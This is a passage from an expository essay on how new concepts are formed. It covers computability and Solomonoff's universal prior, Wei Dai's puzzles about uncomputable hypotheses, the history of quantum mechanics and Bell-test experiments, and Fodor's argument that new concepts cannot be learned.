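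Logicians disagree about whether the thesis can be proved. Turing thought that all arguments for it were bound to be "appeals to intuition". Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition, which would hide the need to keep checking it. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a proof is possible, because a calculation is a kind of logical deduction and Turing machines can find every valid deduction in first-order logic. But his argument also assumes that first-order logic can express every step of any mathematical argument, and this assumption seems to rest on intuition too.

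Once mathematicians had the concept of computability, they could use it as a building block for other ideas. Gödel used it to extend his 1931 theorem from one formal system to every consistent system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. Later researchers used it to describe an extremely broad learner in a few lines.

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next one. Its hypotheses are computer programs. Take a universal machine that reads a program bit by bit and prints output that it can't erase, and choose each bit of the program by flipping a coin. The *universal prior* of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

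$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that make the machine's output begin with $x$, excluding those with unneeded bits at the end. Here $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A given ten-bit program has probability 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves it. The learner's probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is the sequence $x$ followed by a 1.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the main guarantee, which applies the general limit on a Bayesian learner's log loss to programs. Suppose that some computable predictor gives the sequence $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$, and that describing this predictor to the universal machine takes $k$ bits. The mixture then contains that predictor with a weight of at least about $2^{-k}$. The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so $M(x) \geq 2^{-k}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

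$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + k$$

The left-hand side is the learner's total log loss. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the observed bit a probability of 50%, and two if it gave it 25%. The universal prior can therefore lose at most $k$ more bits than its rival in total, however long the sequence gets.

This bound holds for every sequence, including those no program could generate. If the data come from a computable process, even a random one, the learner's probabilities also converge to the true ones with probability 1.

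However, the learner is uncomputable. Calculating $M(x)$ exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print $x$, which is a version of the halting problem. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed $x$ so far. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern, however it is designed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963. For any computable predictor, he constructed a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor considered no more than 50% likely. Because the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, and a short program can generate it perfectly. But the predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the pattern.

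### The alien's black box

Solomonoff's learner gives some weight to every computable world and none to any other. In *is induction unformalizable?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens who tell humanity that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query an hour, and provide a free sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior, so it announces that such boxes have zero probability and that the sample must have been right by chance.

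The box is logically consistent. Turing introduced the *oracle*, a source of answers that no Turing machine can compute, as Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* recounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two moments, so it could run any program and see whether it halts. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't forbid such a machine, because it is about what people can do by following rules.

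Dai concludes that people could come to believe in the box but the AI never could, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. His story is unfair to the AI in one respect, though. Suppose the scientists submit the first million programs on some fixed list. A short program can reproduce all the correct answers if it contains the number of those programs that halt, which takes only about 20 bits to write down because it is at most a million. The short program runs all the listed programs side by side until that many have halted, then reports that the rest never will.

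The universal prior therefore gives the box's million answers a substantial weight, and its total log loss on them is a few dozen bits plus the fixed length of the rest of the program. It would have predicted nearly all the answers with confidence, leaving no reason to attribute them to chance. The prior can do this only because it is itself uncomputable. But that program works only for those million queries, and the next million require a new number. No program in the mixture gives the right answer to every query, so the claim that the box really solves the halting problem still has a weight of zero.

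Dai considered giving the learner more powerful hypotheses. If they include machines with access to a halting oracle, the learner can give the box positive weight. But the same proof shows that these machines have their own halting problem, and the learner gives zero weight to a box that solves it. He also tried weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. This weighting leaves out a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory, because set theory can't define its own truth. Sterkenburg finds the same regress in the theory of prediction, where a diagonal argument like Putnam's works at every level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputability.

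### A short description that every prior neglects

Four years later Dai found a more general argument, which resembles Berry's paradox. The paradox is that the phrase "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in fewer than twenty English words" defines that integer in only fourteen words.

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, takes any probability distribution $P$ over the positive integers and a tiny threshold that is easy to write down. His choice is one divided by 3↑↑↑3, a number equal to a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s in it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, only finitely many integers can have a probability above the threshold. Let $x$ be the smallest integer below it. This sentence and a definition of $P$ together describe $x$, so a prior that favours everything with a short description ought to give $x$ far more than the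 threshold. But $P$ doesn't, by the definition of $x$. (If $P$ takes very long to define, a smaller threshold restores the argument.)

In the same discussion, Dai gave a version that does not depend on how much probability a short description deserves. He used a series of shrinking thresholds to build a second distribution, which gives the neglected integers much more probability than $P$ does. The ratio between the two has no upper limit, so $P$ lacks the same kind of guarantee against the second distribution that the universal prior has against computable predictors. Defining the second distribution requires a language only slightly richer than the one that defines $P$. Dai concluded that every formal prior leaves out something describable.

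If $P$ is computable, a program can find $x$ by searching, and the argument is close to Putnam's. If $P$ is the universal prior, no general method reliably finds $x$. A reader of Dai's later list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, objected that Solomonoff's learner would not count such a phrase as a description, since nobody can compute the number from it. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds the number and shows it to us. Another reader suggested that people would then extend the word "computable" to cover whatever the device does. That would deal with this device, but Dai could repeat his argument for the new prior based on the extended definition.

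Dai is right that no definable prior can assign high probability to everything that has a short description, but whether this is a defect depends on what a prior is for.

### Predicting well and believing the truth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to predict observations at least about as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to them. Suppose a physicist believes in halting oracles and makes predictions accordingly. If the physicist's brain is computable, some program makes the same predictions, and the prior's mixture already includes that program. The prior will therefore predict almost as well as the physicist, whatever the universe is like.

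Dai accepted that a computable person can't win a prediction contest against the universal prior, but he looked for other contests that a person could win. In one, each player guesses the next bit and scores a point for being right. An adversary with uncomputable powers works out which bit the universal prior considers more likely and always produces the other one. The universal prior then gets every bit wrong, while a player who always says "0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee is about log loss. He expected the universal prior's probabilities to approach 50% here, so it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treats the bits as coin flips. Hardly any learner would do well against an opponent that could predict its guesses and always did the opposite, so this contest reveals little about the universal prior in particular.

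The more serious disagreement is about what a learner should be able to represent. Suppose the alien box reports that a program searching for a counterexample to some conjecture will never halt. A person who believes the box is always right concludes that the conjecture is true. Solomonoff's learner can predict both the box's report and the person's announcement of a theorem. But its hypotheses only predict which bits come next, and none of them includes the claim that the box is always right. One question on Dai's list is whether such a learner would be "good enough", in the sense that it would do as well as any other agent we might build, even without what we would call correct beliefs.

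Yudkowsky's argument seems decisive for a learner that has to predict. It leaves Dai's point unanswered for a learner that has to explain what it observes, or one with a goal about things it never observes directly. Either learner would need the concept itself, and could lack it even if its predictions were accurate.

### What survives approximation

Nobody can compute the universal prior, so its practical value depends on approximations. One obvious approximation is to consider only programs up to a certain length and run each for a limited time. Solomonoff described his prior as a "gold standard" that real systems could approach.

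Another difficulty is that the prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. In most languages, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever". But one can design a language in which the second is shorter, and a learner based on it may expect a 1 after seeing ten 0s. The standard reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, and with probability 1 all the universal priors converge on the same predictions for data from a computable source.

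According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders of Solomonoff's method can't claim both that convergence makes the choice of language harmless and that computable approximations make the method usable. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. Two approximations may fail on different sequences, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. The uncomputable priors do converge, but nobody can use them.

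Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate the universal prior" is useful advice. For any computable learning method, one can choose a universal machine and time limits that make the method count as an approximation. Every approximation also loses the one property that made the universal prior special, its success on all computable patterns. He thinks the advice then amounts to little more than a suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible.

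He applies this to the neural networks that tend to compute simple functions when their weights are random. This tendency resembles the universal prior, but he regards it as one bias among many and recommends asking which kinds of data it suits. This seems right, because a computable learner always starts with restrictive assumptions, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't determine which ones to choose. The theory is still useful as a limiting case, because it separates failures that more computing power would fix from those it wouldn't.

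### Reasoning about what nobody can compute

One reader of Dai's list suggested studying how an AI might invent the concept of uncomputability by asking how people did. The history is fairly clear. In the 1930s, logicians defined what a procedure is, found a way to write procedures as numbers, and then reasoned about all of them at once. None of this required an oracle or any other uncomputable ability. The halting proof is a short series of ordinary logical steps that a computer can check.

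People can also use the concept to make decisions, as another of Dai's games illustrates. The Busy Beaver number $BB(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any $n$-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. No program can compute $BB(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an $n$-state machine still running after $BB(n)$ steps will never halt. Dai imagines a sequence of $BB(1)$ 1s, a 0, $BB(2)$ 1s, a 0, $BB(4)$ 1s, and so on, with $n$ doubling each time. The first three runs of 1s have lengths 1, 6 and 107. The length of the fourth has too many digits to write out.

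Before each bit, a player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 pays $1/2^{100}$ whatever the next bit is. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. After the first few runs, a person who understands the sequence should always bet on 1. The next 0 is so far away that the payments for betting on 1 will add up to vastly more than 1 before it arrives, and the person cannot work out when that will be. The person can prove that always betting on 1 beats always betting on 0 without being able to calculate what either strategy will earn.

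According to Dai, an agent that bets using the universal prior does worse. After a run of length $L$, it gives a probability of more than $1/2^{100}$ to the next run ending at some easily described point, such as exactly $2L$. It therefore bets on 0 there and loses a payment that the person collects. This happens in run after run, so its total shortfall grows without limit. Each loss is tiny compared with the winnings, though Dai also described a sequence whose runs grow slowly, which makes the mistakes more frequent. The stakes are too small to matter in practice, but the game shows that a guarantee about log loss need not carry over to every kind of decision, and that a person can profit from knowing facts about a quantity that nobody can compute.

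The universal prior leaves out the halting box because its hypotheses are programs that generate data. A learner whose hypotheses were sentences in a logical language could write down "this box answers correctly for every program" and give it some probability. Like people, it could not work out everything that follows from the sentence. By Dai's Berry argument, some describable things would still lie outside its prior, so it would also need a way to extend its language as it learned.

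However, someone can have the concept without knowing the answers. Turing defined a sequence whose $n$th digit is 1 if machine number $n$ keeps printing digits forever, and 0 if it doesn't. The definition takes one sentence, but no machine can compute the whole sequence. As far as Turing knew, people might be able to find as many of its digits as they liked, but not by a single method. After enough digits, they would need "an essentially new method" to get more.

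## Quantum indeterminacy: replacing the idea of a state

Turing started with a familiar word, "procedure", and gave it an exact meaning. In quantum mechanics, the equations came first. Physicists could use them to get the right answers without agreeing on what the symbols stood for, and they still disagree today.

Quantum mechanics changed the concept of a physical system's *state*, meaning everything about the system at one moment that affects what it will do next. In Newton's mechanics, a particle's state consists of its position and its momentum (its mass times its velocity). Both have exact values at every moment, whether or not anyone knows them. Anyone who knew the states of all the particles and the forces between them could use Newton's equations to calculate the system's whole future.

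### From energy elements to arrays of numbers

In 1900 the physicist Max Planck found a formula for how much light of each colour a hot body gives off. It matched the measurements, but he could not derive it until December, when he treated the energy of the body's vibrating charges as a whole number of equal portions. Each portion had size $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency of vibration and $h$ is a new constant. Planck later called this step "an act of desperation", as *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing* (2000) recounts.

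Historians disagree about whether Planck thought energy really comes in portions. Darrigol, in *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum*, traces the dispute to a 1978 book by Thomas Kuhn, who argued that Planck had not meant to break with continuous energy. Kragh (2000), in *Max Planck*, holds that Planck didn't see the consequences at first and became a revolutionary against his will.

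In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that an atom can have only certain separate energies. When it drops to a lower one, it emits light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant, $h$. This explained why hydrogen glows only in a few sharp colours, but Bohr knew it contradicted Newton's mechanics. For the next ten years physicists guessed at formulas that would turn into the classical ones at high energy levels.

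The German physicist Werner Heisenberg replaced the guessing with a rule in the summer of 1925. *Understanding Heisenberg's 'magical' paper of July 1925* (Aitchison, MacManus and Snyder) reconstructs his steps. In classical physics, an electron's repeating motion is a sum of vibrations whose frequencies are multiples of a single frequency. In the light from an atom, each frequency instead belongs to a pair of levels, and the frequencies for successive drops add up, so the frequency for the drop from level 3 to level 1 equals the one for 3 to 2 plus the one for 2 to 1.

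Heisenberg gave up describing the electron's path, which nobody could observe. In its place he put a square array with an entry for every pair of levels, from which one can calculate how often the atom makes each jump. He then had to work out what the square of the position would mean. To make the frequencies come out right, each entry had to add up all the routes through an intermediate level:

$$(x^2)_{31} = x_{31}x_{11} + x_{32}x_{21} + x_{33}x_{31} + \cdots$$

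Under this rule, multiplying array $x$ by array $y$ generally gives a different result from multiplying $y$ by $x$. Heisenberg considered this a "significant difficulty". Born (1954), in *The statistical interpretation of quantum mechanics*, recalled that he thought about the rule for a week before he recognised it as matrix multiplication, which he had learned as a student and Heisenberg had never met. Max Born and his pupil Pascual Jordan then showed that the arrays for position $x$ and momentum $p$ obey

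$$xp - px = \frac{ih}{2\pi}$$

where $i$ is $\sqrt{-1}$. If $x$ and $p$ were ordinary numbers, the left-hand side would be zero.

*Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) identifies the decisive step as a change in how the theory represents physical quantities. Heisenberg kept the classical equation of motion but let $x$ stand for an array of numbers. Beltrami had similarly changed what the word "line" stood for, but his lines were familiar curves in a familiar plane, while Heisenberg's arrays gave no picture of an electron. Wolfgang Pauli soon used the arrays to calculate the energy levels of hydrogen correctly. According to Born, nobody could doubt the theory after that, although its meaning was "by no means clear".

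### Probabilities and uncertainty

In early 1926 the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published an apparently rival theory that describes an electron by a wave $\psi$ spreading through space and gives the same energy levels for hydrogen. He soon proved the two theories equivalent. He thought the wave was the electron itself, a cloud of charge that changed smoothly and predictably. The physicists in Göttingen, where Born worked, objected that instruments such as Geiger counters register electrons one at a time.

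In *On the quantum mechanics of collision processes*, Born (1926) applied Schrödinger's equation to an electron that hits an atom. The wave arrives from one direction and leaves in all directions, but each electron leaves in only one. Born concluded that the wave gives only the probability of each direction. His main text bases this probability on the size of the wave, and a footnote corrects this to the square of its size. In its modern form, the *Born rule* says that the probability of finding a particle near a point is proportional to $|\psi|^2$ there, where $\psi$ is the wave function. Born considered whether unknown properties inside the atom might determine each result, but he had no evidence for any, and wrote that he tended "to abandon determinism in the atomic world".

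In 1927 Heisenberg imagined locating an electron with a microscope. Light of a shorter wavelength gives a sharper image, but it also gives the electron a larger kick of unpredictable size. He estimated that the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum is about $h$. The modern version of this *uncertainty relation* concerns the spread of results when people measure many particles prepared in the same way:

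$$\Delta x \, \Delta p \geq \frac{h}{4\pi}$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ are the standard deviations of the measured positions and momenta. For an electron confined to about the width of an atom, the spread in speeds is at least 600 kilometres per second. For a one-milligram grain of sand located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum spread is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ metres per second, which is too small to detect.

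The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001) describes a debate, never completely settled, about whether the uncertainty relation limits what people can know about a particle, what they can meaningfully say about it, or what properties it has. Heisenberg admitted that one can work out a particle's exact position and momentum at a past moment by measuring its speed and then its position. But these values are useless for predicting anything, and he considered it a matter of taste whether to call them real.

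### What a quantum state contains

The simplest quantum states describe the *spin* of an electron. Measuring spin along any direction has only two possible results, such as "up" or "down" for a vertical direction and "right" or "left" for a horizontal one. A classical state would list the result for every direction. A quantum state is a vector, here a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. (The numbers can be complex, but these examples don't need that.) The probability of "up" is $a^2$, and the probability of "right" is $(a + b)^2/2$.

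| How the electron was prepared | Vector | Chance of "up" | Chance of "right" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | (1, 0) | 100% | 50% |
| Down | (0, 1) | 0% | 50% |
| Right | (0.71, 0.71) | 50% | 100% |
| Left | (0.71, −0.71) | 50% | 0% |
| Up or down, depending on a coin toss | Unknown | 50% | 50% |

No vector makes both "up" and "right" certain, so the theory has no state in which the vertical and horizontal spins both have definite values. The same is true of position and momentum, though the state vectors there have infinitely many entries.

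The third and last rows show how a quantum state differs from a classical state that someone is unsure about. Both give "up" half the time, but a horizontal measurement gives "right" every time in the third row and only half the time in the last. If "right" meant "either up or down, but nobody knows which", the two rows would give the same results. In the fourth row, the positive and negative numbers cancel, which ordinary probabilities can't do because they are never negative.

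This is a reconstruction in the sense of the first section. "Position" and "momentum" still name measurable quantities, but the theory no longer assumes that a particle has exact values of both. Physicists still use the old kind of state for planets and grains of sand, where the difference is far too small to matter.

The old kind of state could still be right for electrons. Perhaps each electron carries a hidden instruction for every direction, and preparing it as "right" scrambles its vertical instructions. For a single electron, this explanation can reproduce all the quantum probabilities. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued from the behaviour of pairs of particles that quantum mechanics leaves something out. In 1964 the Northern Irish physicist John Bell found that measurements on pairs of particles could test the idea of hidden instructions.

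### Bell's theorem

Suppose a source sends one particle to laboratory A and its partner to a distant laboratory B. Each laboratory measures spin along one of two directions, chosen at random, and records +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics allows *entangled* pairs, whose joint state does not split into a separate state for each particle. In the pairs Bell considered, measurements along the same direction always give opposite results. To keep the signs simple, we reverse the sign of all B's results, so that they always agree with A's when the directions are the same.

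This agreement alone is not mysterious, because the particles could have left the source with matching instructions. The test uses directions that differ. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the pre-set results for the two directions at A, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ those for the two directions at B. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) proposed in 1969 to study the combination

$$S = A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1 = A_0(B_0 + B_1) + A_1(B_0 - B_1)$$

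Each value is +1 or −1. If $B_0$ and $B_1$ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, $S$ is 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs lies between −2 and 2.

Nobody can measure all four values for one pair, because each laboratory measures along only one direction at a time. But if the choice of directions is independent of the pre-set values, the pairs measured with any one combination of directions are a fair sample of all the pairs. Experimenters can then estimate the average of each product separately and combine the four averages.

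For entangled pairs, quantum mechanics predicts that the average product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In this example, A's directions are 0 and 90 degrees, and B's are 45 and −45 degrees. The table compares the quantum prediction with that of a simple hidden-instruction model. In that model, each pair shares an arrow pointing in a random direction, and a laboratory records +1 if the arrow is within 90 degrees of its measuring direction.

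| Product | Angle between directions | Average in the arrow model | Average in quantum mechanics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A_0B_0$ | 45° | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $A_0B_1$ | 45° | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $A_1B_0$ | 45° | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $A_1B_1$ | 135° | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| $S$ | | 2 | $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ |

The arrow model already reaches the limit of 2, so no cleverer set of instructions could do better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) explains that the limit doesn't depend on determinism. It also holds if the particles carry only probabilities for each result, provided that each particle's response doesn't depend on what happens in the other laboratory. Averages between −1 and 1 then replace the four values, and $S$ still cannot exceed 2. Adding chance to the old picture is not enough to match quantum mechanics.

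### The experiments

In 1972, after 200 hours of measurements, Stuart Freedman and John Clauser found that pairs of photons (particles of light) violated Bell's limit. A similar experiment by Richard Holt and Francis Pipkin in 1973 agreed with the limit and contradicted quantum mechanics. Clauser repeated their experiment with a different isotope of mercury and again found a violation. He suggested that strain in the glass bulb holding the mercury vapour had distorted Holt and Pipkin's result.

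For decades, every experiment left open at least one of two loopholes. If detectors miss many particles, the ones they detect may not be typical. If the laboratories are too close together, a signal at the speed of light could transmit the choice of measurement at one to the other in time to affect the result.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality*, closed both gaps at once. They used two electrons, each held in a tiny diamond in a separate laboratory at Delft University of Technology. Each electron emitted a photon, which travelled through optical fibre to a third station roughly midway between the laboratories. If the two photons arrived in a certain pattern, the electrons were entangled and the trial counted. A laser then made each electron glow or stay dark, depending on its spin. The team recorded a dark electron as −1,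 so every trial produced a result.

Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel the 1,280 metres between the laboratories. In each laboratory, a random number generator chose the measurement direction and the measurement began within 0.48 microseconds. The measurement took another 3.7 microseconds, so each laboratory had its result before any signal about the other's choice could reach it. Only about one attempt in 160 million produced entanglement, and 245 trials therefore took 220 hours.

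The result was $S = 2.42 \pm 0.20$. If the world obeyed Bell's conditions, the chance of a violation at least this large would be at most 3.9%, even if the equipment's behavior could depend on earlier trials. This is modest evidence on its own, but two experiments with photons closed the same gaps later that year, and one of them exceeded the limit by 11.5 standard deviations.

### A hypothesis space that no prior can rescue

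Bell's argument holds for any mixture of pre-set values among the pairs. A prior over local hypotheses is another way of mixing them, so it can't raise the expected value of $S$ above 2. A learner that considers only local hypotheses will settle on the best of them and remain wrong, much as the coin learner remained certain that its coin was fair.

In an ideal experiment, quantum mechanics predicts that the product of the two results will have its more likely sign in 85% of trials, while no local hypothesis can predict more than 75%. The local learner therefore loses about 0.046 bits more per trial, on average, than a learner that uses the quantum probabilities. After 1,000 trials, the evidence typically favours quantum mechanics over the best local hypothesis by nearly 100 trillion to one.

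The coin learner needed only one more hypothesis. Here, adding a million more elaborate local hypotheses would change nothing, because they all share the limit. The learner has to give up one of the assumptions behind the proof:

- **Locality:** each result depends only on conditions in its own laboratory and on what the particles brought from the source, and this shared past fully explains why the results are correlated.
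- **Independent settings:** the choice of directions is unrelated to what the particles brought with them.
- **Single results:** each measurement has exactly one result.

Some physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft, reject the second assumption. They think something in the past links the particles to the choice of directions, a view known as superdeterminism. Experimenters have tried to make such a link implausible by using light from distant quasars or input from about 100,000 volunteers to choose the directions. One team combined random bits with the digits of $\pi$ and data from films such as *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*.

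These precautions cannot exclude a link that goes back far enough. But Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected in 1976 that the same suspicion could dismiss any experiment that relies on random choices. This objection seems strong. In a medical trial, for example, someone could claim that, despite the coin tosses, the treatment group happened to get the patients who would have recovered anyway. Bell agreed that the assumption was reasonable, though he said he would listen if someone produced a detailed theory without it.

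### Whether the world contains chance

Two well-developed theories reproduce the quantum predictions without fundamental chance. In *Bohmian mechanics*, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides their motion. Results look random only because nobody knows the starting positions precisely. The theory gives up locality, since a particle's velocity can depend on where its entangled partner is at that moment, however far away. People can't use this to send messages, but the theory needs a single "now" across all of space, which Einstein's relativity doesn't have.

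In the *many-worlds* view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, Schrödinger's equation always holds and every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. This drops the assumption that a measurement has a single result. The equation is deterministic, but an observer in one branch sees only one result and could not have predicted which. The main difficulty is explaining why, if every result happens, people should expect each with the probability given by the Born rule.

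Other theories keep chance as a basic feature. Spontaneous collapse theories alter Schrödinger's equation so that the wave occasionally shrinks at random to a definite result. In the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of Bohr's and Heisenberg's views, a particle's properties have no fixed values until someone measures them.

*Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, in Scientific American, reported a 2025 survey of more than 1,100 researchers. The Copenhagen interpretation was favoured by 36%, views on which quantum mechanics describes only information by 17%, many-worlds by 15%, Bohmian mechanics by 7% and spontaneous collapse by 4%. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct, while the rest considered it merely adequate or useful. Experiments may narrow the choice, and one team argued in 2025 that its measurements of particles passing through barriers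 contradict Bohmian mechanics. Bell's theorem and its tests rule out local theories in which measurement results are set in advance, but leave open whether anything happens by chance.

Born argued that classical physics had never justified its claim to determinism either. He imagined a particle bouncing without friction between two walls. If the walls are one metre apart and the measured speed is off by one millimetre per second, after about 17 minutes the particle could be anywhere between them. Since no measurement is exact, he thought it made no physical sense to speak of exact values. His example shows that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability. But even when nobody can predict a classical particle's motion, the particle still has a position and a momentum in the theory, so this unpredictability would not have required a new idea of a state.

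### Predicting without the concept

A learner could predict the Delft results well without any concept of a quantum state. It would only need to store a table of how often the two results agree for each of the four combinations of directions. The universal prior, for example, gives some weight to every computable table of this kind. Bell's limit doesn't apply, because the learner sees both directions before predicting the pair of results, and the table doesn't include any explanation of how the results come about.

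The table doesn't help if someone turns one of the detectors by ten degrees. A learner that has found the cosine rule can predict the results at any angle, but not the colours of light that hydrogen emits. With the concept of a quantum state, it could treat both as cases of the same theory and apply that theory to systems it has never observed. It could reuse the concept to build hypotheses without any view on what the state vector represents, as the physicists in Göttingen did in 1925.

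Better predictions need not settle that question. When electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits, they gradually build up a striped pattern on a detector behind it, like the one overlapping waves make. The 2025 survey asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits. Of those who answered, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% said the question is meaningless, though all of them would predict the same stripes.

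## Whether the new concepts could be expressed in the old ones

Lobachevsky, Turing and Heisenberg all seem to have acquired concepts their teachers lacked. From 1975 onwards, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, in increasingly strong versions, that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept. Many colleagues found this absurd, but they still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

### Fodor's argument

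Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give the transcript of a symposium where Fodor summarised his original argument in three steps:

1. People learn a concept by forming hypotheses and testing them.
2. They can state a hypothesis only in concepts they already have. They therefore can't learn a *primitive* concept, meaning one that no combination of other concepts defines, because the correct hypothesis about it would have to contain it.
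3. Most concepts are primitive, so people do not learn most of their concepts.

Suppose an experimenter points out which objects are "daxes", and a dax is anything small or red. A learner who has the concepts "small", "red" and "or" can combine them and test the resulting hypothesis. A learner with no concept of red can't state the right hypothesis, so further examples won't help. Bayes' rule has the same limit, since it never adds a hypothesis. Fodor's sense of "primitive" is narrow and excludes the chess fork, which a beginner could define from the rules.

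*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) says that Fodor based the third step on the failure of many attempts to define ordinary words. He made an exception for technical terms introduced by definition, such as "prime number".

Fodor later decided he didn't need the third step. To learn that bachelors are unmarried men, he argued, a person has to test a hypothesis about unmarried men, and anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept of a bachelor. He concluded that people can't learn even the concepts they can define. But he thought some concepts might be neither inborn nor learned, and might arise through another process, such as the imprinting that attaches a duckling to its mother.

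The revised version sets a very low bar for having a concept. A chess beginner would have the concept of a fork as soon as they know how the pieces move, even if it takes them a year to notice one. Deigan (2023) makes a related objection in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*. Many models of the mind produce hypotheses by random sampling, so a learner can hit on one by luck without being able to produce it at will. Someone who guesses a stranger's phone number once still doesn't know it. If having a concept means being able to use it reliably, a learner can test a hypothesis before acquiring the concept. This objection applies only to learners that rely on chance, but it shows where Fodor's argument is weak, because Fodor treats thinking of something once as having a concept of it.

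### Three definitions in older mathematics

By Fodor's earlier standard, the three historical cases belong with "prime number". The mathematics of the time could define all three concepts.

| New concept | A definition in older terms | What people lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic plane | The inside of a disc, with arcs that meet the edge at right angles (and diameters) as its lines | A reason to think the geometry was consistent |
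| Undecidable problem | The set of programs for which some whole number encodes a finished run | An exact definition of a procedure |
| Quantum state | An endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1 | A reason to describe an electron this way |

Greek geometers could have drawn every line in the Poincaré disc. The definition in the second row works because the full record of a program's finished run is a finite string of symbols, which Gödel's method turns into a whole number. "Program $p$ halts" then means "some number encodes a finished run of $p$", which we can write using only addition, multiplication and logical words. The set of halting programs, each coded as a number, therefore has an exact definition in arithmetic, although no program can decide which numbers belong to it.

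In the third row, a complex number is just a pair of ordinary numbers with a special multiplication rule. Infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum make up what mathematicians now call *Hilbert space*. David Hilbert was studying such lists nearly twenty years before Heisenberg's paper.

These definitions capture a structure, but not everything people mean by the new words. An astronomer who suspects that space is hyperbolic is talking about light rays, not arcs in a disc. The list of complex numbers likewise becomes a theory of electrons only when somebody says that it describes an electron and gives a rule for getting probabilities from it. Physicists could state that rule in familiar words like "measurement" and "result".

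So a lack of expressive power did not hold these people back, at least in the mathematics. Saccheri and Lambert had the right hypothesis and rejected it. The other two cases are more typical of discovery, because in each the definition was one of an enormous number that nobody had any reason to write down.

### What a shorter description is worth

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't increase what a mind could express in principle, but they think a mind can still learn concepts. They argue that a universal machine can already carry out every possible computation, and that people can follow the rules of such machines and reason about them. If thinking is a kind of computation, then an idealised mind with unlimited memory has no expressive power left to gain. Even the concept of uncomputability requires no more power, because having it doesn't require solving the halting problem.

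A new concept makes a practical difference to real minds because their memory is limited. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't form a thought that needs six, but if it gives one name to the first three symbols and another to the last three, the same thought takes only two.

The effect on search is much larger. Suppose a patrol robot accepts four commands: go forward one block, turn left, turn right, and wait. To circle a block and face the same way again, it repeats "go forward, turn right" four times, for a total of eight commands. A route that circles five blocks in a row, with one step forward between circuits, takes 44 commands. There are $4^{44}$ sequences of that length, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. A computer that tested a billion a second would need almost ten billion years to try them all.

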